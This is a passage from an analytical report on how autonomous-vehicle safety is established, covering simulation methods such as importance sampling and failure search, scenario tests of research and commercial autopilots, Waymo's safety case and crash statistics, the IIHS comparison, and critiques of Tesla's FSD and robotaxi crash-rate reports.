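The unlisted term is much harder to bound. If a fleet drives 3 million miles without meeting a new kind of situation, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on f_u of one per million miles. Nobody can test p_u for an unknown situation, so a cautious assessor would set it to 1, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile. Reducing that bound to 10⁻⁸ would take 300 million miles without a new kind of situation. A fleet could establish the same bound on its total crash rate by driving the same distance without a crash.

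Fleets keep meeting new types of situation. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next encounter will be of a new type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of encounters. If a fleet has logged 10 million encounters and 20 types appear only once, about one encounter in 500,000 will be of a new type. The estimate is too low if the software that sorts the recordings puts new types into existing categories, for example by filing an overturned lorry under "stationary vehicle".

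A type of crash that is absent from early road data can still occur later, as happened with Waymo. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) reported in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* that Waymo's cars had avoided some types of crash common among human drivers, including all collisions with fixed objects. They counted both actual contacts and those that simulation predicted would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Waymo's cars later collided with chains and gates, and a recall followed in 2025.

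### Importance sampling

Most simulated cut-ins are uneventful, so random sampling spends most of its computing time on cases that reveal little. Importance sampling runs the dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the probability of test x on the road and q(x) its probability in the simulation, each crash counts as p(x)/q(x) of a crash. The estimate from n runs is

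(1/n) × (sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that end in a crash).

Suppose the other car leaves a gap of less than 10 metres in one cut-in in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 1% of those and in none of the others. Its crash probability is then 10⁻⁶ per cut-in, so random sampling would take about 100 million runs to record 100 crashes. If the tester instead draws half the runs from the tight cut-ins, 20,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. Tight cut-ins are 5,000 times as common in this simulation as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/5,000, and the estimated crash probability is 100 × (1/5,000) ÷ 20,000 = 10⁻⁶.

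Subset simulation, a related method, splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. The tester might measure how often the cars come within 5 metres of each other, how often they then come within 1 metre, and how often those cases end in a crash. If each figure is 1%, the crash probability is 10⁻⁶. Each probability is conditional on the step before, so this calculation does not assume independence, as multiplying two sensors' miss rates does.

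Importance sampling works well only if the tester has guessed correctly which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes in one in 100,000 ordinary cut-ins, perhaps because its detector misses an unusual trailer. Its true crash probability is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 ordinary runs contain no such crash. If they contain none, the estimate stays around 10⁻⁶, about one-eleventh of the true value. The 100 crashes in tight cut-ins would still give that estimate a misleadingly small margin of error of about 10%.

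### Searching for failures

Developers do not always need to know how often a fault occurs to fix it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes estimating the probability of failure from two kinds of search. Falsification looks for any set of events that makes the system violate its specification. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable such set, so engineers can fix a crash that follows a 9-metre cut-in before one that requires a rarer 2-metre cut-in.

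In an adaptive search, an algorithm acts as an adversary and uses the result of each run to choose the next test. It might control when the other car brakes or how fast a pedestrian walks, and use the smallest distance between the vehicles as a score. If a tighter gap reduces that distance from 12 metres to 4, the algorithm tries a tighter gap still. Corso and colleagues describe versions that use optimisation, path planning or reinforcement learning, where the adversary learns how to respond to each traffic state. Many of these problems have dead ends where every small change makes the situation safer, so the algorithm also has to try tests far from the most dangerous ones it has found.

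A crash found by a search proves that the software can fail in the simulator, but finding no crash proves much less. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because the rule needs cases drawn at random in the proportions found on the road. Corso and colleagues describe a system as safe if no failure turns up after "adequate exploration", so the tester must justify what counts as adequate.

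The score can also steer the search away from a fault. Suppose a detector misses white lorries against a bright sky, but the car keeps a comfortable distance from every other vehicle. The scores then won't lead the search to try a white lorry, and it may run a million tight cut-ins without finding a failure. Developers can test the search by planting known faults in the software and counting how many it finds, although real faults may be harder to find.

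### Tests that are too easy or impossible

Some scenario tests reveal nothing about a car's judgement because there is no conflict to resolve. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two cars approach a merge at the same constant speed and can collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If a tester picks both distances at random between 0 and 100 metres, a car that ignores the other will pass 81% of the tests. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about published counts of incidents per mile, which omit how many conflicts the car had to resolve.

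Other tests are impossible to pass. One search tool, AV-Fuzzer, produced 192 accidents, but a later manual analysis attributed 151 of them to the scripted vehicles around the car. Failure counts can also include the same failure many times. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four of the accidents were distinct.

### Critical tests of eight autopilots

To avoid both problems, Li, Sifakis and colleagues built tests that are difficult but always have a safe solution (*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, 2025). The automated car has to merge, change lanes or cross a junction. Except at traffic lights, another car approaches at the speed limit with right of way. A stationary car blocks the road beyond. The automated car can wait, or go if it has time to clear the junction and room to stop behind the stationary car.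 For example, if it needs four seconds to clear the junction and the other car is approaching at 10 m/s, that car must be at least 40 metres away.

Li and colleagues first measured how quickly each autopilot accelerated and braked. They then calculated the smallest distances at which it was safe to go, and tested distances above and below these in the CARLA simulator. The approaching car ran the same autopilot as the car under test, so a collision counted against that autopilot whichever car caused it.

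They tested four published end-to-end autopilots (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive) and compared them with four modular ones they had tested earlier (Apollo, Autoware, and the built-in autopilots of the CARLA and LGSVL simulators). The table shows the percentage of tests with a safety failure near the point where the right decision changes from waiting to going.

| Manoeuvre | Four modular autopilots | Four end-to-end autopilots |
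|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 0.8% to 31.5% | 2.5% to 9.5% |
| Changing lanes | 10.5% to 29.4% for three; one never went | 12.5% for one; three never went |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 47.5% to 61.2% | 60.3% to 71.5% for three; one failed throughout |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 16.7% and 27.9% for two; one never went from half its starting states; one failed throughout | 6.7% and 16.0% for two; one never went; one failed throughout |

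Li and colleagues conclude that the two groups handled critical situations about equally badly. These results do not support the view that either a modular design or joint training is enough to make a car safe. They are also weak evidence about commercial cars, because the end-to-end autopilots were research models with top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 m/s (14 to 23 km/h). The tests deliberately concentrated on the hardest decisions, so the percentages are not crash rates.

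The end-to-end autopilots differed more clearly from the modular ones in how consistently they behaved. All four failed some tests despite passing harder ones. These failures made up 1.7% to 7.3% of the tests in the manoeuvres where they occurred. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo failed in this way, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. In one set of merging tests, InterFuser merged safely when the stationary car beyond the merge was closer, but sometimes collided when it was further away. LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres away, but waited when Li and colleagues added a second car behind the first, which should have made no difference.

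This inconsistency undermines the common shortcut of testing a system at the boundary and inferring that it would pass every easier test. A test result applies only to the values tested, or to a range over which the tester has some other reason to expect the same behaviour. Results can vary even between runs of the same test. InterFuser produced four different verdicts in five runs of one merging test, including a safe merge, a safe wait and a collision.

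Concentrating on critical cases can also miss simple faults. The critical tests at traffic lights began as the light turned yellow, and InterFuser and MILE usually crossed in time, so the tests missed that both would drive through a light that was already red. The CARLA Leaderboard, which sends cars along routes of about 0.6 to 1.6 kilometres in simulated traffic, exposed this fault. However, it found no merging accidents for three of the four autopilots, while the critical tests found them for all four.

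The Leaderboard's scores are also unsuitable for the risk sum. Each score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each incident. A car that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anything. Background vehicles caused 25 of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, and the score does not account for this.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

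Waymo uses scenario tests to check whether its car responds to other people's surprising behaviour at least as well as an attentive human would. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes this testing as one of several programmes that inform the company's release decisions. The scenarios come from systematic lists of manoeuvres, human crash data, recordings of ordinary driving and Waymo's own road tests.

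The human reference is a computer model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Engineers fitted its response times to data from drivers who were watching the road when something unexpected happened. Kusano and colleagues simulate the model braking, swerving left and swerving right, and count only the best outcome, which gives it an advantage over a human, who has to choose one. They also give it faster responses in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles.

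Waymo groups the tests by type of conflict and by the other road user. To pass, its car must, in every group, have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model, so good results with vehicles cannot make up for bad results with pedestrians. A collision between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of a serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 1.5% for a child on foot and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

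The list of tests changes with the city. When Waymo prepared to expand from the suburbs of Phoenix to San Francisco, it found that its cars were 50 times as likely to encounter more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds in San Francisco as in the suburbs. In San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, people on scooters and skateboards passed at speed close to the cars 17 times as often as in the suburbs. Waymo added tests in which, for example, someone breaks away from a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

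The tests do not produce a crash rate, because Waymo does not weight them by how often each situation occurs. Waymo also favours tests near the limit of what the reference model can avoid. A car that collides in 18 of 100 such tests would pass if the model collides in 20, but neither number measures how often the car would crash on the road.

Kusano and colleagues argue that adding very easy tests would not change the comparison, because the car and the model would have the same outcome. That is true only if a car that handles hard situations also handles easy ones, which was not always the case for the research autopilots. Waymo uses other methods, including hazard analysis and simulated drives, to find failures in situations that the model could easily handle.

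### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Waymo also uses computer reconstructions of real fatal crashes. Kusano and colleagues report that when the NIEON reference model replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error, it prevented 84% of the serious-injury risk. This result does not measure how well Waymo's car drives. It shows that the model is a demanding standard, but a car that only matched it in these crashes would still leave 16% of the risk.

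Reconstructions help estimate how many human crashes an automated car might prevent, but they cannot reveal the crashes it might add, because they cover only situations in which a human driver crashed. A car could avoid all of those crashes and still brake suddenly for a shadow or drive through a chain that a human would have seen.

### What the simulator has to reproduce

How realistic a simulator must be depends on the inputs to the software under test. A modular planner that takes a list of objects needs only their positions, speeds and types. The simulator does not have to draw a pedestrian's coat or model raindrops on a lens, so it can run many tests with little computation.

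Tests that give the planner a perfect object list can make the complete car look safer than it is. If perception reports a pedestrian 0.4 seconds late, a car travelling at 15 m/s loses 6 metres of stopping distance, and these tests leave out that delay. The tester can add delays and missed objects to the list, but they have to occur in the situations where the real system produces them. If the real detector mostly misses people who step out from behind vans, spreading random misses evenly over all pedestrians would understate the risk.

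An end-to-end model needs simulated camera images or other sensor data, so any rendering error can affect the test. A flaw too small for a person to notice might cause a failure that would never happen on the road, or give the network a cue that helps it avoid a failure it would have there. The same applies to a hybrid planner that receives embeddings as well as objects, since only an encoder working on sensor data can produce the embeddings.

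How realistic simulated images look to a person is a poor guide to how a network will respond to them, as Ghalan and colleagues found with their fog model. A developer can measure the difference by giving the network matching real and simulated scenes and comparing its responses. The comparison needs repeating after retraining, because the retrained network may respond to details that the old one ignored.

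Waymo avoids part of the problem by building most of its collision avoidance tests from sensor data recorded on a test track. Engineers can change the positions and speeds of other road users to make a recorded encounter more dangerous. They use fully simulated sensor data when a track test would be too risky or impractical, such as at high speed or with a light-rail train.

### Comparing simulation with the track

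A simulator that gives consistent results may still be inaccurate. Kusano and colleagues ran the full test set about ten times with the same software. The 95th percentile of the change in a group's score was 1.5% for collisions and 0.6% for serious-injury events. This shows that chance has little effect on Waymo's results. CARLA can produce different sensor data from the same situation, so Li and colleagues ran every test five times.

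Waymo checks its simulator by repeating about 70 scenarios on a test track before each start of driverless operation, using the same software. The car drives itself towards soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists and is allowed to hit them. Waymo requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most of the tests, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, which generally means it slowed down no sooner.

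This compares the complete software directly in both settings, and Kusano and colleagues report that the simulator is conservative. But the first requirement concerns totals, so the simulator could predict five collisions in the wrong tests and still meet it. Even if the simulator predicted an outcome at least as bad as the track result in all 70 tests, the 3/n rule would only show that its predictions are too favorable in fewer than about 4% of similar cases. The comparison also leaves out collisions with other vehicles, because the targets have to be soft enough for the car to hit.

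## Waymo's readiness argument and Tesla's crash-rate reports

Waymo and Tesla both publish crash rates. Waymo first decides, based on other evidence, to let its software drive, then uses its fleet's crash record to check that decision. Tesla's public case for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies mainly on its crash rates.

### How Waymo argues that a release is ready

In 2023, Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, in *Building a credible case for safety*, set out the form of Waymo's safety case. It explains the system, the methods behind it and the measures used to test it, and it includes the test results. Its conclusion is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk when they drive without a human. The argument has three steps:

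1. Waymo has identified the hazards and set acceptance criteria for them.
2. A release that meets those criteria poses no unreasonable risk.
3. This release meets them.

For the third step, Waymo assesses the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations for every new combination of software and hardware. The collision avoidance tests that Kusano and colleagues describe are one source of evidence about behaviour.

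The second step is harder to support. Favaro and colleagues say a company must justify why its criteria are sufficient and why its way of evaluating them is credible. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) reports that Waymo does this through its Case Credibility Assessment, which examines whether the claims, arguments and evidence are reasonable and trustworthy. Like any list of requirements, the criteria can leave out a hazard, and Waymo had approved the software running in the vehicles that later hit chains and gates.

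Waymo uses its own approval guidelines to decide whether a release is ready. It says the safety case provides an independent analysis of whether this process is appropriate, but its explanation doesn't name the analysts. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* says that after a release, the company monitors whether the cars meet the measures it used to approve the release.

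Outsiders can download Waymo's list of crashes and its mileage in each city. These files do not include the results of pre-release tests or show which release candidates Waymo rejected, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo rejected half its candidates or approved them all.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table gives crashes per million miles. The crash counts were calculated from Waymo's percentages and its totals of crashes avoided, and the intervals were calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses.

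| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% |

At the human rate, drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injuries over the same distance. The upper end of Waymo's interval corresponds to about nine, which would still be an 85% reduction.

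The improvement varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, almost half of all their injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. They had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, while human drivers would have had 13, a difference that Waymo does not mark as statistically significant.

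### How Waymo constructs the human rate

Waymo takes its own crash data from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. The human figures come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these figures towards the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the human mileage total includes the miles of both drivers in a two-car collision. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

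Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes, using NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 instead of 3.8, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

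Some differences remain between Waymo's driving and the human driving it is compared with. The human mileage data do not distinguish day from night, and none of the cities gets much snow. Human-driven cars are also older on average. To account for age, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims from 25 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims, so newer vehicles cannot explain most of the difference. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

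Waymo does not publish a separate fatal crash rate because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison, and that reason seems right. Human drivers on similar roads in four of its cities had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles between 2021 and 2024. At that rate, they would have about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo had three crashes in its most serious category, which includes all fatal crashes. If all three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having three or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance.

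Waymo uses its safety case to argue, before release, that its cars are "safe enough", and says that these statistics do not establish this. It argues that a good record builds confidence in its approval process, and therefore in the next release and the next city. This argument requires future releases and cities to resemble those the process has already handled. Waymo mostly pools results across software versions, so the public totals do not show how each release performed.

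### An outside study of 50 million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. The researchers studied federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even slight contact during that period, so the researchers read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each rating, and they discussed any disagreements.

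Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 crashes that would or might have been reported, over 49.96 million miles. Their rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Human drivers did a larger share of their driving in Los Angeles than Waymo did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city changes the result only slightly, lowering the human rate to 3.84 and the reduction to 67%.

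The result depends more on how the researchers classified the reports. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes in the sample. Counting all of them would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate, while counting only the 25 the researchers were confident about would give 0.5. To check their classifications, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the incidents they had rated as not reportable. If the same share of Waymo's driverless crashes rated as not reportable belonged in the count, the rate would rise to about 2.3, still 44% below the human rate.

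In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers (3.60 against 3.48 crashes per million miles), but Waymo's figure was based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to show whether Waymo's rate was higher or lower than the human rate. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported an injury crash rate 84% below its human benchmark.

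San Francisco is a better test of how much the choice of benchmark matters. Waymo puts the human injury crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues use police reports from the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its taxis operate and allows for unreported injuries. The injury crash rate for Waymo's cars is 90% lower than the human rate by Waymo's method and 76% lower by Teoh and colleagues' method. For crashes of all severities, the IIHS study finds a rate only 35% lower.

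Nearly half of the crashed Waymo cars in the study were empty, which left fewer people to injure but cannot explain the reduction in crashes of all severities. The study is a preprint, uses Waymo's own mileage figures and applies only to Waymo. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". Teoh and colleagues add that a crash rate below the human average does not by itself make a deployment safe, because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

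### Tesla's collision figures

Tesla updated its safety page for supervised driving in October 2026. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports the figures below, which cover the previous 12 months in North America.

| Group | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
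| Teslas driven manually, without them (pre-2014) | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Estimated US average | 660,164 | 225,322 (estimate) |

A major collision is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint. Tesla also counts impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the preceding five seconds, even if the driver had taken over, and it counts collisions regardless of fault.

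Tesla first compares its cars with the US average, and claims nine times fewer major collisions. It calculates this average from total national mileage and a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. A car can need towing without its airbags going off, so the national figure includes some crashes that Tesla would leave out of its own. The average car on US roads is also more than 12 years old. Tesla estimates the national rate of minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions in its own manually driven cars.

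Tesla's second comparison, which it calls the most direct, is with Teslas driven manually with active safety features. By this measure, FSD has about a third as many major collisions. Both groups have modern safety features and record crashes with similar sensors, so the result is not affected by the age of the national fleet or by the difference between counting towed vehicles and counting airbag deployments.

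This comparison is the strongest part of Tesla's argument because the sample is so large. The cars had 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles with FSD engaged, enough to estimate the rate to within about 5%. If Tesla moved the whole fleet to a new version every month, each version would have about 130 major collisions, enough to distinguish a change of about a quarter between consecutive versions from chance. Waymo's entire record contains 80 airbag crashes, which is too few for such a test.

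### When and where people use the system

A large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for drivers choosing when to use FSD. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles were on highways, where crashes are rarer, compared with 46% of manual miles in cars with active safety features.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman quotes a Tesla figure of 5 million miles per major collision for manual driving, apparently on highways. Combined with the overall rate for these cars, that figure implies about one major collision per 1.36 million miles on other roads. By this rough estimate, people driving manually on the same mix of roads as FSD would have one major collision every 2.5 million miles, and FSD's advantage would fall from a factor of 3 to about 2.4.

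Tesla's European dossier reports that in 2025, the reduction in major collisions compared with manual driving ranged from 69% on arterial roads to 40% on local access roads. These comparisons account for road type, but Tesla acknowledges that they do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Koopman gives the example of sun glare, which reportedly makes FSD switch off and leaves the driver to handle those miles. Such differences would explain the remaining factor of 2.4 if manual miles were 2.4 times as risky as FSD miles on the same type of road. That is a large difference, but Tesla's figures do not rule it out.

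Koopman thinks that a fair comparison might or might not show that FSD makes driving more dangerous, and that Tesla's report supports no useful conclusion. The second claim goes a little too far. The comparison within Tesla's fleet is reasonable evidence that supervised driving with FSD is not much worse than manual driving in the conditions where people choose to use it, though it is weak evidence that the software causes the lower crash rate.

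### Separating the driver from the software

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would measure the software and the supervising driver together. Let e be the number of software errors per mile that would cause a major collision if nobody intervened, and m the share of those errors that the driver fails to correct. Excluding collisions that neither the software nor the driver could prevent, the fleet's rate of major collisions per mile is e × m.

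Suppose the software and a supervising driver together have one major collision per 6 million miles. If drivers correct half the software's errors, the software alone would have one every 3 million miles. If they correct 99%, it would have one every 60,000 miles. The collision record is the same in both cases. More mileage would make the estimate of the combined rate more precise, but it would not separate the software's error rate from the share of errors that drivers correct.

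Tesla's dossier reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes occurred within seven seconds after an attention warning to the driver. This is good evidence that supervised driving is safe. But the more attentive the drivers were, the less the collision record shows about what would happen without them.

The dossier's European results don't fill this gap. Tesla's engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles without a collision that Tesla attributed to FSD's performance. But engineers supervised the driving, and at Tesla's estimate of the average US collision rate, ordinary drivers would have had only about 1.2 major collisions over that distance.

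### The senators' questions

On 16 June 2026, after a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's statistics. In the letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they repeat the objections about towing and older cars and add two that also affect the comparison within Tesla's fleet.

One objection concerns the five-second rule. Suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier, and the driver takes over, struggles for six seconds and crashes. Tesla would count that as a manual collision, which makes FSD look better and manual driving look worse. The federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The other objection is that a crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Tesla's count would then miss some of the most severe crashes, although this could happen with either FSD or manual driving.

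Federal reports are a partial check on Tesla's figures. Electrek (2026) counted a record 207 crashes of customers' Teslas in May 2026, while Tesla's own figures average 132 major collisions a month. The counts aren't directly comparable, because the federal one also includes crashes involving Tesla's older Autopilot system and crashes with a tow, an injury or a pedestrian but no airbag deployment. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how many crashes the five-second rule leaves out. Tesla could show this by publishing its rates with both windows.

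The senators asked NHTSA five questions, with a deadline of 6 July:

- Has NHTSA independently evaluated Tesla's claims?
- Has it asked Tesla for the underlying data and methods?
- Has it evaluated the five-second window?
- Has it evaluated whether automatic reporting misses crashes?
- Why does it let Tesla redact all details of the crashes it reports?

They also want NHTSA to require companies to report their mileage, which it currently does not. NHTSA has described its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a basis for comparing companies. That is a reasonable use for the reports, but it leaves no official crash rate for checking companies' public claims.

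### Tesla's robotaxis with monitors aboard

The robotaxis need a separate analysis because Tesla intends them to drive without a supervisor. Jacobs reports in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that the Austin fleet had nine crashes in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025. That is about one crash every 55,000 miles, with a 95% interval from 29,000 to 121,000. Each car carried a safety monitor who could intervene. Fortune (2026) reported a total of 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, almost the same rate.

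In March 2026, Electrek (2026) reported one further crash, in which a Model Y hit a fixed object at 9 mph. Tesla had withheld the narrative. The previous set of reports had included five crashes, but without mileage for the same period, the drop to one doesn't establish a lower rate.

Jacobs compares the robotaxis with human drivers, who have one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles or so. That makes the robotaxis look nine times worse, but the two figures differ in several ways:

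- The human figure is close to the national number of crashes per mile. Counting crashed vehicles, as the robotaxi figure does, gives one every 300,000 miles.
- Robotaxi operators have to report incidents that many drivers would not take to the police. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.
- The national figure includes motorways and rural roads, while the robotaxis were driving in Austin.
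- The robotaxis had monitors, who may have prevented some crashes.

The first two differences make the robotaxis look worse than they should, while the monitors make the software look better.

The IIHS study allows a closer comparison because it includes a rate for human drivers in Austin, 3.48 police-reported crash involvements per million miles. If a reasonable person would have reported all nine robotaxi crashes, Tesla's rate was about 18 per million miles, or five times the human rate. If a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them, the share Teoh and colleagues found across all companies, two crashes would count and Tesla's rate would be about 4, close to the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025. The robotaxis with monitors therefore probably did worse than human drivers, but nine crashes with redacted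 descriptions are not enough to show by how much.

Tesla's crash rate can also be compared with Waymo's. Waymo reported 372 crashes with nobody in the driver's seat, or one every 134,000 miles, under a rule that captured more trivial incidents. This figure is just outside Tesla's interval. But one of Tesla's nine crashes was in a car park, and the IIHS researchers excluded crashes on private property. Without that crash, Tesla's interval extends to 145,000 miles and includes Waymo's figure.

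### Tesla's robotaxis without monitors

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless robotaxis in October 2026. It covers 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October, two thirds of them in Austin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla*. The report lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag deployments and about 0.5 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

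If the record is complete, the absence of injury crashes is meaningful evidence that the fleet has fewer of them than human drivers would. At Tesla's estimate of the human rate, 9.1 injury crashes would be expected, and the chance of having none would be about one in 9,000. That estimate is about twice the police-reported rate for Austin in the IIHS study, but even at the lower rate the chance would be only about 1%. The airbag result is weaker evidence, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about a 2% chance of it. The absence of collisions with pedestrians and cyclists is almost no evidence, because such a fleet would have a better than even chance of the same result.

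The record is also short, at 3.1 million miles, only 113,000 of them in rain. A fleet with Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would have about a 12% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so the result does not show that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than Waymo's. It also leaves out minor crashes, which made up most of the earlier federal reports. NHTSA is examining reports that the cars exceeded speed limits near schools, which an injury count would not reveal unless somebody was hurt.

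News coverage can easily combine this record with the supervised one. The headline of a Russian report, *5 млн км без единой аварии, в 7 раз безопаснее человека* (2026), credits the robotaxis with driving 5 million kilometres without a single accident and being seven times safer than a human. The article itself says there were no accidents with injuries, and its sevenfold figure is for FSD as a whole, not the robotaxi fleet.

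### What would remain without the fleet statistics

Without its crash record, Waymo would still have an argument for each release, based on its list of hazards, its acceptance criteria and its test results, including results from simulations and scenario tests. But it would lose its best evidence that meeting the criteria leads to safe driving, and outsiders would lose almost everything they can check.

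Tesla's European dossier would also retain the fixed-route tests, the track demonstrations and the evidence about driver attention. But Tesla would have no support for its claim of nine times fewer major collisions, because that claim is a fleet statistic.

The loss would be greatest for the driverless robotaxis. According to TecnoAndroid, the October report consists of mileage, driving conditions and counts of harm. None of that explains why Tesla thought the cars were ready to drive without monitors in January, when it had no driverless record to rely on. The billions of supervised miles could not justify the decision alone, because they do not separate e from m. Tesla may have had other evidence, such as a count of the errors that monitors corrected. If Tesla published such a count, outsiders could estimate how much the monitors had contributed.

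### Architecture or disclosure

The public evidence that distinguishes Waymo from Tesla does not depend on either company's design, although the designs differ. Waymo's model produces structured outputs and a separate layer checks its paths, while Tesla describes an end-to-end network. Teoh and colleagues needed the mileage, a full list of crashes and enough description to judge each one. They could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise, because Cruise had not released suitable mileage figures. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that would or might have been reported to the police. The senators say Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts the details of its crashes.

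Supervision accounts for another part of the difference, but Tesla's driverless miles are more comparable with Waymo's. If Tesla published its robotaxi mileage every month and an unredacted account of each crash, the IIHS method would work for those miles too.

Architecture matters more for evidence from before a release. Waymo could publish error rates for its validation layer and its object list but has not, so its design currently gives outsiders little advantage. A regulator could ask Waymo for the criteria it applied to recent release candidates and the results, including those for any candidates it rejected. The regulator could ask Tesla what standard the robotaxis had to meet before the monitors left, and how often those monitors had intervened. Either company could answer without changing its network.
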